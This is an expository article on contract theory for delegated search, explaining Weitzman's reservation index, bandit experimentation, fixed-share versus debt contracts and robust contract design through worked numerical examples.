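# Contracts and Delegation Rules for Guiding an Agent's Exploration

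## What is the problem of hiring someone to explore?

Delegated exploration is a topic in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party can use payments and rules to influence another whose conduct it cannot fully check. The principal ("she") wants something found, such as a house, a drug, or a cheaper way to make steel, and the agent ("he") does the searching. Exploration means spending money or effort to try options whose value is uncertain, instead of settling for whatever looks best now. The principal and the agent rarely want exactly the same outcome.

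*Designing Exploration Contracts* (Hoefer, Schecker and Schewior, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who hires a house-hunter. The buyer has a rough idea of what each house might be worth and what an inspection costs, but she lacks the house-hunter's skill at judging a house by walking through it. He visits some houses, skips others, and recommends one. She sees the house he recommends, but not which ones he skipped or how hard he looked. She wants the best house for her money, while he wants to earn his fee without too much work and may have his own reasons to favour one house over another.

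The buyer usually pays her house-hunter by a simple rule. *Commissions and Omissions* (Banerjee and Paciorek, 2025), a Federal Reserve note on American estate agents, reproduces a standard Oklahoma contract clause whose options include a retainer due at signing and a percentage of the price due at closing. The average rate that sellers advertised to buyers' agents fell from about 3% in the late 1990s to about 2.7%. For homes sold in the third quarter of 2025, the average commission was 2.42%, according to Redfin's *The Average Buyer’s Agent Commission has Risen Slightly* (2025), or $9,680 on a $400,000 house. Suppose another fortnight of visits would turn up a house at the same price that suits the buyer $10,000 better. The house-hunter earns nothing extra for finding it, but he earns another $242 if he talks her into paying $10,000 more for the house she has already seen.

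There is some evidence, though from the selling side, that agents respond to this sort of gap by waiting longer for a good offer when the money is theirs. *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2005) found that homes owned by estate agents sell for about 3.7% more than comparable homes and stay on the market about 9.5 days longer.

The buyer faces a problem of hidden action, or moral hazard, because she cannot see what the agent does, only some result of it. A different problem, called private information or adverse selection, arises when the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a firm whose engineers propose product changes and test them on live users. Each test takes effort from the engineer and resources from the firm. Before the test, the engineer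 has a better idea than the firm of how good his feature is. The firm learns only whether a noisy test came out well and, later, how the feature fared.

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, trace all such problems to a combination of two ingredients, conflicting aims and information that only one side holds. A principal who could watch everything would write down what the agent must do and penalise him for anything else, and she could leave an agent who shared her aims to decide for himself. When both ingredients are present, she needs an incentive-compatible arrangement, in which the agent does best for himself by doing what she intends.

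The benchmark for what she should intend is the first best, the plan that would maximise the total value for both parties if nothing were hidden. Two models of search give this plan, one for choosing among separate options and one for repeated attempts at a single uncertain project.

### Pandora's box

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a searcher facing a set of closed boxes, each containing a prize. She knows how much each box costs to open and the odds of each prize size, but not which prize is inside. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and may stop whenever she likes. She pays for every box she opens and keeps only the best prize she has found.

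With many boxes the number of possible plans is enormous, and the surprise of Weitzman's paper is how little the searcher has to calculate. She gives each box a number r, its reservation index, that solves

E[max(prize − r, 0)] = cost,

where E stands for the average over the possible prizes. Suppose she already holds a prize worth r. Opening one more box helps only if its prize beats r, and then only by the difference. The index is the prize in hand at which this expected improvement exactly covers the cost of opening, so that she is indifferent between stopping and opening that one box. (Weitzman called it the reservation price; Hoefer and colleagues call it the fair cap.) The rule is then to open boxes in falling order of index, and to stop as soon as the best prize in hand exceeds the index of every box still closed.

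Two boxes are enough to see the rule at work.

| Box | Prize | Cost | Average prize minus cost | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 for certain | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 20 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 2 | 4 | 13.33 |

For box A, 5 − r = 1, so its index r is 4. For box B, 0.3 × (20 − r) = 2, so r is about 13.3. Each box alone is worth 4. The rule opens B first because its index is higher, though most people would probably start with A, which is safe and costs less to open. If B holds 20, the searcher stops, since 20 exceeds A's index. If B is empty, she opens A and takes the 5. Her expected surplus is −2 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (5 − 1) = 6.8, which is the first best for the pair.

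Starting with A yields only 6.5. The searcher would still open B after finding the 5 in A, because 5 is below 13.33, so opening A first saves her nothing. Opening B first spares her the cost of A three times in ten, which accounts for the whole difference of 0.3. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of the model's variants, explains the order in much the same way for a similar pair of boxes.

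Weitzman gives a starker example. A research department can develop process alpha, which costs 15, takes one year and saves either 100 or 55 with equal chances. It can also develop omega, which costs 20, takes two years and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At 10% interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Alpha is cheaper, faster, safer and better on average, but the department should still begin with omega, because that plan is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for beginning with alpha. The difference is small, but the principle is general. The reason to open a box now is the chance of a prize high enough to end the search. How bad the outcomes below the index are therefore does not affect the order, while a longer upper tail raises the index, so long shots tend to come first.

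Another way to read the index explains the name "fair cap". Suppose an outsider pays the 2 for opening box B in return for any part of its prize above 13.33. He collects 6.67 with probability 0.3, which is 2 on average, so the bet is fair. Suppose he also makes the same deal on box A, with a cap of 4. The searcher now opens boxes for free, but she can get at most 13.33 from B and exactly 4 from A. If she takes the better of the two, her expected surplus is 0.3 × 13.33 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.8, the same as before.

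Now suppose the principal hires an agent to open the boxes. He bears the opening costs, and she sees only the prize he hands over. If he hands over 5, she cannot tell whether he opened B and found nothing or never opened it. He also follows Weitzman's rule, but he computes the indices from what he will receive. A contract that gives him only a share of each prize therefore changes the indices and can change the order in which he opens the boxes.

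### A project that may be worthless

Weitzman assumed that the boxes are independent, so the contents of one reveal nothing about the others. He warned that his rule does not readily extend to cases where the searcher learns as she goes. Much research involves such learning. For example, a chemist who has failed with a compound ten times has learned something about how likely the eleventh attempt is to succeed.

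Economists model this as a bandit problem (named after the slot machine), in which a person repeatedly chooses among options whose returns they can learn only by trying them. Later work on contracts relies heavily on the version in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005). One option is safe and has a known return. The other is either good, producing successes at random moments, or bad, producing none. The paper's examples are a new drug that may be no better than a placebo and an unexplored oil site that may be dry.

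A version with separate trials is easier to compute. A project is good with probability β. A trial of a good project succeeds with probability λ, and a trial of a bad project always fails. After a failed trial the belief that the project is good falls to

β(1 − λ) / (1 − βλ).

The denominator is the overall chance of a failure, and the numerator is the chance that the project is good but fails anyway. A single success proves that the project is good.

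Suppose β and λ are both 1/2, a success is worth 24, and each trial costs 2. No one needs more than one success.

| Trial | Belief that the project is good | Chance of success | Expected gain from the trial | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 6.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 4.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 2.40 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 1.33 | 2 |

The first three trials are worth their cost and the fourth is not, so the efficient plan is to give up after three failures. Its expected surplus is 5.75. After three failures, the believed probability that the project is good has fallen to 1/9, below the 1/6 at which a trial just pays for itself. The money already spent doesn't affect the decision. Giving up may still be a mistake, since the project could be good, and Keller and colleagues point out that even an optimal plan sometimes abandons a good option.

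In the model of Keller and colleagues, a good option keeps paying after the first success, which makes a searcher more persistent. If a good risky option pays twice what the safe one does on average, a searcher who counted only today's return would switch to the safe option once the believed probability that the risky one is good fell to 1/2. When the discount rate equals the success rate, the best cut-off is 1/3. Between 1/2 and 1/3, the searcher accepts a lower average return today for the chance of learning that the risky option is good.

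*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies the one-success version with an agent whose effort the principal never observes. After a month without a success, the principal cannot tell whether the project is bad, the agent was unlucky, or he did not try. Only the agent knows which months he worked, so his belief about the project can come to differ from the principal's. He can gain from this difference, which complicates his pay later on.

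### Selling the project

In principle, a simple solution is for the principal to sell the whole project to the agent for an upfront fee and let him keep everything he finds. In the example with two boxes, she charges 6.8. He can't recover the fee whatever he does next, and he receives the full prize and bears the full cost of exploring, so he opens B first and A only if B is empty, as she would want. He breaks even on average, and she collects the entire first-best surplus without watching him. For the project in the table, she would charge 5.75, and he would choose to stop after the third failure.

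The result holds well beyond these examples. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, describe the linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share α of the value he produces. When α = 1, he picks the action that maximises total welfare, but without the fee the principal would keep nothing. Halac and colleagues show that the sale also reaches the first best in the bandit problem, provided that the principal knows the agent's ability and therefore what price to ask.

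Outright sales of this kind are nonetheless rare, probably because the agent can lose money. In the two-box example, he ends up with 20 − 2 − 6.8 = 11.2 with probability 0.3. With probability 0.7, he pays for both boxes, finds only the 5, and loses 4.8. A house-hunter or a junior researcher may not have 6.8 to put down, and the law may forbid an employer to collect it. Under this constraint, called limited liability, the agent cannot be made to pay the principal, or can be made to pay only up to a cap.

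Laffont and Martimort work out what it costs to motivate the agent in the simplest case, where he either makes an effort or does not. Suppose effort costs him 2 and raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6. He will make the effort only if his pay after a success exceeds his pay after a failure by at least 2/0.4 = 5. If the principal can fine him, she can pay him 4 for a success and fine him 1 for a failure, which gives him 2 on average and just covers his effort. If she cannot fine him, she must pay 5 for a success and 0 for a failure, which gives him 3 on average. The extra 1 is a rent, meaning expected pay beyond what is needed to cover the agent's costs and his outside option. The rent also distorts the principal's decision, because she will ask for effort only when it brings her at least 3, although it is worth having whenever it brings her at least 2.

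A cap on the agent's losses can also encourage too much exploration when the result may be harmful. Liu and colleagues consider paying the engineer a share of his feature's long-run value. If the firm can charge him only a limited amount for a harmful feature, he bears less than his share of the losses, so a test may be worth running for him even if its expected value to him and the firm together is negative.

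Limited liability does not always hurt the principal. Hoefer and colleagues prove that in the box problem she can get the full first-best surplus without any fee if the agent cares only about his pay and she can set a separate payment for every prize in every box. Such a contract has to be very detailed, and the result does not cover the house-hunter who prefers some houses for his own reasons.

Even an agent with money may refuse the sale because he dislikes the gamble. A 70% chance of losing 4.8 is unappealing to someone with a mortgage, even if the average outcome is zero. A risk-averse agent will buy only at a discount, so a principal who can bear risk more easily would do better to keep some of it. But the more she insures him, the less he cares how the search turns out. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the loss from this compromise is larger when the agent is more averse to risk, when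 effort is more costly, and when results are a poor guide to how hard he worked.

### Payments, restrictions and information

If the principal cannot sell the project, she can still pay for results, such as by offering a share of the prize, a bonus for a success by a certain date, or a larger reward for some finds than for others. Under hidden action, she cannot refund the agent's search costs because, as Hoefer and colleagues stress, she does not know which boxes he opened. Dütting and colleagues suggest payment by result for AI systems that write marketing campaigns, whose providers usually charge by the amount of text or by subscription.

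Restrictions can guide an agent without payments. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, describes the basic set-up, in which the agent sees the options and proposes one, and the principal has announced beforehand which proposals she will accept. Suppose an unpaid agent gets a private benefit of 3 if she adopts the prize in A and 8 if she adopts the prize in B, and bears the opening costs himself. His indices are 2 for A and 1.33 for B, so he opens A, proposes it and stops. She gets 5. If she announces that she will accept nothing worth less than 10 to her, he gains nothing from opening A. He still opens B, because his expected benefit of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 exceeds the opening cost of 2. She now gets 20 with probability 0.3, or 6 on average. If his benefit from B were only 6, he would open neither under the same rule, and she would get nothing.

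She can also change what he knows without changing his pay or restricting his choices. *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives* (2026) deals with a sender who controls one option and decides what to tell a searcher about it before the search begins. Suppose a searcher keeps whatever he finds in the two boxes but does not know the chance that B contains the 20. If he estimates that chance at q, B's index is 20 − 2/q, which exceeds A's index of 4 when q is above 1/8. A credible report that raises his estimate from 0.1 to 0.2 is therefore enough to make him open B first. Marketplace rules can have a similar effect when they determine which sellers customers see. This is because a seller who expects more customers after a good trial has a reason to run it, even without a bonus.

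## What does a fixed share of the reward do to the agent's search?

The simplest way to pay for results is a linear contract, which gives the agent the same share α of every prize. An estate agent's commission is similar, but it is a share of the price rather than of the house's value to the buyer. If the principal can pay a share of the value itself and the agent cares only about his pay, he ranks prizes as she does. He still searches differently, because he bears the whole cost of each inspection but receives only part of what he finds.

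### Sharing the prize but not the cost

Under a share α, the agent's index z for a box solves

E[max(α × prize − z, 0)] = cost.

Dividing both sides by α gives

E[max(prize − z/α, 0)] = cost/α.

This is Weitzman's equation with z/α as the index and cost/α as the cost. The agent searches exactly as the principal would if opening each box cost 1/α times as much. For example, giving the agent half the reward has the same effect on its search as doubling every cost.

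Higher costs lower every index, so the agent stops sooner and never opens a box whose index falls below zero. He may also open the boxes in a different order, because the indices do not all fall by the same amount. If a box holds a single prize with probability p and is otherwise empty, its index is the prize minus cost/p. Each extra unit of cost therefore lowers the index by 1 for box A, which holds 5 for certain, and by 3.33 for box B, which holds 20 with probability 0.3. An efficient search often starts with boxes that have a small chance of a large prize, and a small share of the reward tends to make the agent open them later.

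A costs 1 to open and B costs 2, so if the agent gets a share α of the reward, their indices are 5 − 1/α and 20 − 6.67/α. The agent opens B first only if α is at least about 0.378.

| Share α | What the agent does | Expected prize | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opens nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Opens A and stops | 5 | 4.00 |
| 0.333 | Opens A and stops | 5 | 3.33 |
| 0.378 | Opens B, then A if B is empty | 9.5 | 5.91 |
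| 0.444 | Opens B, then A if B is empty | 9.5 | 5.28 |
| 1 | Opens B, then A if B is empty | 9.5 | 0 |

The best share is 0.378, but a principal who raised the share gradually from 0.2 might never reach it. Her earnings would first fall from 4 to about 3.11 while the agent's behavior stayed the same. At 0.378, the agent switches to the first-best plan and her earnings jump to 5.91. That plan is worth 6.8 in total, and the agent keeps the remaining 0.89 as rent.

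Costs can discourage new ideas in the same way. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models an investor who offers an entrepreneur a share of the value of a breakthrough. The entrepreneur is happy to work, but each new approach is costly to come up with, so he spends too long on the approaches he already has and tries fewer new ones than the first best requires.

### Finding the best share

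Hoefer and colleagues show that the principal does not have to list all the agent's plans to see which one each share would produce. Listing them would be impractical, because even ten boxes can be opened in more than 3.6 million orders.

Their argument starts with how one box's index, measured in the agent's pay, changes with α. Only the prizes that pay the agent more than the index enter its equation. While these prizes stay the same, the index rises linearly with α, and its slope changes when a prize crosses the index. Box B's index changes slope once, at α = 1/3. Below that share, the index is 6α − 2, which is negative, so even finding the box empty is a result above the index. Above that share, only the 20 counts, and the index is 20α − 6.67. Hoefer and colleagues prove that every change makes the slope steeper and that the index of a box with m possible prizes has at most 2m + 1 linear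 pieces.

The agent can change his plan only at a share where two indices cross, where an index crosses the pay for some prize, or where an index passes zero. These shares, together with 0 and 1, are the critical values. In the example they are the six shares in the table. Between two neighbouring critical values, the agent's plan and the expected prize stay the same. The principal keeps a fraction 1 − α of that prize, so she does best at the lower end of each interval and needs to compare only the critical values. With n boxes, their number grows at most in proportion to n²m. A computer can find them all, and the principal's earnings at each, in time that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem.

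The method assumes that an indifferent agent does what suits the principal. At exactly 0.378 the two indices are equal, and if he opened A first he would stop there and leave her with 3.11. She can avoid this risk by offering 0.38, which earns her 5.89. Pashkovich, Skitsko and Xing (2026) prove in *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids* that when many plans tie under a fixed share, the best one for her is the one on which the agent expects to spend the most. The more expensive of two tied plans must bring him more pay, which he gets only by delivering more value.

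### Paying only for the excess

At the best share, the principal pays the agent 1.89 for the reward of 5 in A and 7.56 for the reward of 20 in B. She overpays by 0.89 in both cases. A payment of 1 would have covered the cost of opening A, and 6.67 would have been enough for B, which costs 2 to open and yields the payment three times in ten. A share of 20% is enough for A and 33% for B, but a single share for both must be higher still before the agent will open B first.

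Hoefer and colleagues instead pay the agent, box by box, only the part of the prize that exceeds the box's first-best index. B's index is 13.33 and A's is 4, so he receives 6.67 for the 20 and 1 for the 5. The principal keeps 13.33 if B holds its prize and 4 if it does not, or 6.8 on average, which is the whole first-best surplus. The agent has taken the place of the outsider who paid to open the boxes in return for anything above the fair cap. (If the cap were the same for every box, this would be a debt contract.)

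This works for any number of boxes. The agent's expected pay from each box equals the cost of opening it, so all his indices are zero and he is willing to open the boxes in whatever order the principal prefers. He insists only on stopping as soon as he finds a prize that pays him something. Such a prize exceeds the first-best index of its own box, and therefore the index of every later box in the principal's order, so the principal would also want him to stop there.

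The agent earns no rent because he has no chance of success from a box he leaves closed. The agent in Laffont and Martimort's example does earn rent, because he could succeed by luck without any effort.

The drawback is that the agent does just as well by opening A first, taking his 1 and stopping, or by opening neither box. Dütting and colleagues point out that a small change in the payments breaks these ties. Paying 6.70 for the 20 and 1.01 for the 5 makes him strictly prefer to open B and then, if necessary, A, and the principal still earns 6.78. But she must know the costs and probabilities precisely. If B costs 2.1 to open instead of 2, the chance of receiving 6.70 no longer covers the cost, and he leaves B closed.

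### An agent with favourites

The principal may no longer get the full surplus if the agent cares which prize she ends up with. Suppose again that the agent gets a private benefit of 3 from A's prize and 8 from B's, and that he opens A and stops if she pays him nothing. His indices are 2 for A and 1.33 for B, so a bonus of 0.67 on B's prize makes them equal. If he then opens B first, she earns 0.3 × 19.33 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.3, compared with the 6 she could get by refusing small prizes. Together they get 11.3 from the search. The agent keeps 2 of this, the same amount he could have had by opening A for his own benefit, and she cannot charge him a fee to get it back.

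In search, an agent's private benefit can't be treated as a reduction in the cost of the action that produces it, as economists can usually do elsewhere. Hoefer and colleagues explain that the agent enjoys the benefit only if the prize that provides it is finally chosen, so the benefit changes the cost of a whole search plan, not the cost of opening a particular box.

They find the best contract in two special cases. In one, the boxes are binary, meaning each contains either one particular prize or nothing. A bonus of 1 on the prize raises the box's index by exactly 1. Once the agent is willing to open a box, the only reason to pay more for it is to raise its index to that of a box he would otherwise open earlier. The algorithm takes the boxes in order of their indices without bonuses, tries each of these options for the current box, and keeps the best. It never has to revise an earlier choice.

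In the other case, the boxes are identical and the principal values only one kind of prize. Suppose there are ten boxes, each costing 0.1 to open. Each box has a 0.1 chance of containing a prize worth 3 to the principal and nothing to the agent, a 0.1 chance of containing a prize worth 2 to the agent and nothing to the principal, and a 0.8 chance of being empty. The agent is willing to search without payment because he might find his own prize. His index for each box is 1, so when he finds the principal's prize, a payment of 1 is enough to make him stop and hand it over, which leaves her with 2. If she pays nothing, he keeps looking for his own prize and gives her hers only if he fails to find one.

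With four boxes left, he fails with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so offering no payment is worth 1.97 to her, slightly less than 2. With three boxes left, he fails with probability 0.73, and offering no payment is worth 2.19. She should therefore pay 1 for a prize from any of the first six boxes and nothing for one from the last four, although all ten boxes are alike. Hoefer and colleagues prove that some optimal contract always has this form, with one payment for an early phase and another for a late phase, though either phase may be empty. They leave open whether an efficient method exists for all boxes and all private benefits.

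### When the principal cannot tell the boxes apart

So far the principal has been able to pay differently for the same prize from different boxes, but often she cannot. For example, a client who hires a freelance data scientist sees how well the final model performs, but may not know which method produced it or how many others he tried. Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2024) give this example in *Sequential Contracts*. They studied the box problem at about the same time as Hoefer and colleagues, but with pay that depends only on the result.

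The restriction can reduce what the principal earns. Suppose two boxes each contain a 10 with probability 1/2, and one costs 1 to open and the other 3. If the principal can tell the boxes apart, she pays 2 for a 10 from the cheap box and 6 for a 10 from the expensive one, and earns the full surplus of 5. If she must pay the same for any 10, paying 6 makes the agent willing to open both boxes but earns her only 3. She does better to pay 2, which earns her 4, though the agent then leaves the expensive box unopened. Since the only prize is a 10, any payment for it is a fixed share, so a more elaborate contract would not help her.

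Ezra and colleagues also find that the best share can be computed in polynomial time, by a similar argument about critical values. For contracts with a separate payment for each result, they give an efficient method when the number of possible results is small and fixed. The general problem is open. They show that the number of search plans a contract might have to induce can grow very quickly with the number of results.

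All of this assumes that the boxes are independent. When they are correlated, even a contract within a constant factor of the best is NP-hard to find, so an efficient algorithm for finding one would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient algorithm. Ezra and colleagues prove this using projects that either succeed or fail. Suppose there are many cheap methods, each of which works in 1/k of all possible circumstances. In one case, some k of them together cover every circumstance. A share of three quarters then persuades the agent to work through those k methods, and the principal keeps at least a quarter of the prize. In the other case, the methods always overlap so heavily that the agent does nothing until his share is nearly the whole prize, when it becomes worthwhile for him to use one expensive method that always works. The principal needs to know which case she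 is in to decide whether to offer three quarters or almost everything, and that is hard to work out.

The principal faces a different difficulty when the agent may hand over several finds. Pashkovich and colleagues consider an investment firm whose agent surveys opportunities one by one and then picks a set that satisfies a diversification rule. They assume the rule is a matroid, a mathematical structure that covers many natural limits on which items can go together. The agent's problem remains easy, because he can still use a version of the index rule to decide what to survey next. But the principal may be unable to calculate what he will bring her. Her earnings depend on the chance that an opportunity is still useful when he reaches it, given what he has already found. Pashkovich and colleagues show that finding the best share is essentially as hard as computing such chances.

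An efficient method exists for nested quotas, such as at most five investments of which at most two are in energy. For rules based on networks, such as choosing links that form no closed loop, the problem is #P-hard, which places it among the hardest counting problems. Simulating the agent's search many times still gives a good approximation in some cases, such as when the opportunities do not differ too widely in expected value.

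### How much can a fixed share lose?

In the example with A and B, insisting on a fixed share costs the principal 13% of what she could earn. It can cost her far more. Dütting and colleagues describe a family of problems in which a fixed share never earns more than 1, however many actions are available, while a general contract earns nearly as much as the number of actions. Hoefer and colleagues turn each action into a box with a certain prize. With each prize ten times the last, the first four boxes look like this:

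| Box | Prize | Cost | Prize minus cost | Share needed to get it opened | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

Under a fixed-share contract, moving the agent from one box to the next requires raising his share so much that the principal gains nothing from the larger prize. A general contract can pay him 996.3 for the prize of 1,000 and nothing for the others, which earns her 3.7. Each further box adds 0.9 to her earnings under the general contract. If the prizes grow by larger steps, each box adds closer to 1, and with n boxes the loss from using a fixed share approaches a factor of n.

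A fixed share is calculated on the gross prize, but the principal and the agent can only divide what remains after costs. In box 4, costs are more than 99% of the prize. A fixed share that covers them must also give the agent more than 99% of every other prize, which makes the smaller boxes attractive to him again.

Few real searches have prizes and costs like these. Dütting and colleagues report that the loss is at most a factor of n when the agent has n actions, and that it grows no faster than the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest expected rewards, and likewise for costs. A very large loss therefore requires many actions, widely spread rewards and widely spread costs. More moderate spreads can still cause a substantial loss. With ten boxes whose prizes double from 1 to 512, a general contract yields 5.5 in the same construction, compared with 1 for a fixed share.

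The bound of n does not apply directly to n boxes, because the actions are complete search plans rather than single boxes. For boxes, Ezra and colleagues show that the loss is at most of the order of n²m. They also find a case with only three possible results in which the loss is of the order of n. Every success in this case is worth 1, but the chances of success and the costs roughly double from one box to the next. Successes come in two recognisable kinds, and for each box the probability of one kind equals the cost of opening the box. The principal can therefore exactly cover the agent's costs by paying 1 for a success of that kind and almost nothing for the other. Under a fixed share, the principal has to pay the same for both.

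By contrast, Keppo and Li (2025), in *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, prove that the loss from a fixed share is never more than a factor of two in their model of investment advice. A senior partner can put money into a safe asset that returns 1 or a risky one whose average return is above 1 in a good state and below 1 in a bad state. A junior colleague studies the risky asset, at a cost that rises with his accuracy, and recommends whether to invest. In their numerical example, the best share is 1/12, which leads him to be right 75% of the time and leaves the partner with 1.008. A better contract pays him a fixed bonus when he recommends investing and the return is high, or recommends passing and the return is low. He is then always right, and she keeps 1.1.

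The proof of the factor of two sets the share at zero, so it has little to do with how well a share motivates anyone. The partner can ignore the adviser and choose whichever asset has the higher average return, which always gives her at least half of what she could earn with perfect and free information. In the family of boxes, the principal can get only the prize of 1 in the first box without paying for effort, while the best plan is worth almost n. The guarantee of a small loss therefore comes from the assumption that the principal can do reasonably well without the agent.

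The partner can also lose most of the benefit of the agent's advice while staying within the factor of two. In the numerical example, both assets return 1 on average, so she would average 1 without advice. Advice paid for with a fixed share adds 0.008, while advice under the better contract adds 0.1, about twelve times as much.

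## Is a fixed share still best when the principal does not know the agent's options?

A principal who hires an expert often knows only one of his options, such as the standard method in the industry. She may be unable to list the others or assign them probabilities. One cautious way to judge a contract is by its guarantee, which is what it earns her under the least favourable set of options that includes the ones she knows. A contract with the highest guarantee is called robustly optimal.

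Carroll (2015) proved in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* that a fixed share is robustly optimal when the agent makes a single choice. The result attracted attention because fixed shares are common in practice, while the best contract for a fully known problem is often complicated.

### Why a share protects the principal

Suppose the principal knows only about box B, which costs the agent 2 and holds a prize of 20 with probability 0.3, so the expected prize is 6. For now, assume the agent picks just one thing to do and hands over the result.

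With a share α, he can earn 6α − 2 from B, and he will choose something else only if it earns him at least as much. His pay is always α times the prize, so whatever he chooses must have an expected prize of at least 6 − 2/α. The principal keeps the rest of that prize, which comes to at least

(1 − α)(6 − 2/α).

The guarantee is largest, at 1.07, when the share α is about 0.577. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu, 2022) gives the general formulas. The best share is √(cost/expected prize), and it guarantees the principal (√expected prize − √cost)². If she knows several projects, she should base the share on the one with the largest √expected prize − √cost.

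No other contract has a higher guarantee. Suppose the principal pays p for a 20, nothing for an empty box, and any amounts for other prizes. The agent may have a free project that yields a 20 with a smaller chance than B does, and otherwise nothing. If p is 11.55, he earns 1.46 on average from B after costs, and he earns the same from the free project if its chance of a 20 is 12.7%. If that chance is slightly higher, he prefers the free project, and the principal keeps 8.45 about 12.7% of the time, or 1.07 on average. The same calculation for any other p gives the formula above with α = p/20. Payments for other prizes don't matter because neither project produces them.

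A debt contract, which pays the agent only the part of the prize above a fixed level, does very badly here. If the level is 13.33, the agent receives 6.67 from a prize of 20 and just breaks even on B. He then prefers a free project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize of 20, which earns the principal about a cent on average.

### Why search favours debt

*Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) changes one assumption of Carroll's model by letting the agent open several boxes in turn and hand over whichever prize he likes. The free long shot then becomes harmless, because if he tries it and finds nothing, he can still open B.

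The risk now is that the agent settles for a modest prize he can get for certain. A house-hunter paid a percentage who already knows of a passable house next door may show it to the buyer and stop searching. Under a share α of at least 1/3, B's index is 20 − 6.67/α, so the agent takes any free, certain prize above that index and leaves B closed. Durandard and colleagues show that, for any contract under which neither side loses from a larger prize, the principal needs to check only two cases: the known box alone, and the known box with one free, certain prize.

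| Contract | Principal's payoff with B alone | Certain prize that ends the search | Principal's payoff from that prize | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 0.333 | 4.00 | anything above 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| Share of 0.400 | 3.60 | just above 3.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Share of 0.476 | 3.14 | just above 6.00 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Share of 0.577 | 2.54 | just above 8.45 | 3.57 | 2.54 |
| Debt of 13.33 | 4.00 | just above 13.33 | 13.33 | 4.00 |

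The smallest share that gets the agent to open B leaves the principal with all of B's surplus if B is the only box, but with almost nothing if the agent can get even a very small prize elsewhere. A larger share protects her better against small prizes but leaves her with less when there are none. The best compromise is a share of 0.476, which guarantees 3.14.

The debt contract guarantees the principal 4. No contract can guarantee more, because B may be the agent's only option and he will not search at a loss. The debt level is B's index, 13.33, so the agent just breaks even on B. He will stop before opening B only if he has a sure prize above 13.33, and the principal then receives 13.33 from that prize.

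Debt suits search because it resembles the reservation index, which also depends only on the part of a prize above a threshold. A debt of 13.33 lowers the index of every box by 13.33, so the boxes the agent still wants to open stay in the same order. In Carroll's model, by contrast, the value of a project is its average prize minus its cost, and the principal fears that the agent will gamble on a project with a low average. In a search, she usually benefits from his gambles because he can keep looking if they fail.

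Selling the project to the agent for 4 would also guarantee the principal 4, but she would never get more. Under the debt contract, she gets more whenever the agent has a good enough box that she did not know about, and he needs no money upfront.

### Choosing among debt-like contracts

Debt is not the only contract with this guarantee. Durandard and colleagues prove that a contract is robustly optimal exactly when it meets two conditions:

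- The agent's pay for a prize y is never more than max(y − s, 0), where s is the surplus of the known box.
- His expected pay from the known box equals the cost of opening it.

For box B, s is 4. The principal must therefore pay nothing for prizes up to 4, keep at least 4 of any larger prize, and pay 6.67 for a 20. This leaves her considerable freedom over what to pay for prizes between 4 and 20. She could use pure debt, or debt plus equity, which gives the agent a share of everything above a lower level than under pure debt. She could also use a capped payout, which gives him everything above a lower level than under pure debt until his pay reaches a limit.

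These contracts can earn her very different amounts when the agent has other boxes. The table compares them with the best fixed share, assuming that he breaks ties in her favour.

| Contract | Only B | B and A | B and a free, certain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.6% of the prize | 3.14 | 4.98 | 5.24 |
| Everything above 13.33 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 11.00 |
| 41.7% of the part above 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 7.50 |
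| Everything above 4, up to 6.67 | 4.00 | 6.80 | 4.00 |

Box A costs 1 to open and holds 5. Under pure debt the agent gets nothing for a 5, so he never opens A, and the principal does worse than with a fixed share. The capped payout gives him exactly 1 for a 5, which is enough to earn her the whole surplus of both boxes. But the same contract pays him 6 for a guaranteed 10, and he then has no reason to open B. The three debt-like contracts tie under the worst-case criterion, so the principal needs another reason to choose among them.

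Durandard and colleagues give three such reasons, assuming that the known box could yield a prize of any size (which B cannot). Pure debt is the only optimal contract if the agent can draw from the same box as often as he likes, as when an oil company drills repeatedly in one field. He then has to keep drawing until the prize exceeds the debt. This raises the guarantee from the surplus of a single attempt to the index of the box, which with B's numbers would be from 4 to 13.33.

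Debt plus equity suits a principal who can hide part of the prize. A publisher, for example, may put too little effort into selling a book or move some of the revenue elsewhere. Suppose each unit she diverts is worth k to her. She will report the full prize only if she keeps at least k of every additional unit, and under pure debt she keeps nothing above the debt level. Among contracts under which neither side loses from a larger prize, debt plus equity is the only optimal one once k reaches a threshold, which is about 0.58 with B's numbers. Advances against royalties work similarly, because the author earns nothing more until the book has earned back the advance, and then receives a share.

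A capped payout is the only optimal contract if the agent is risk-averse and the principal is not. Very high pay for very large prizes does little to motivate him, so she caps it and lowers the debt level instead, which makes his income less variable. Sellers of companies often accept such terms when part of the price depends on later performance.

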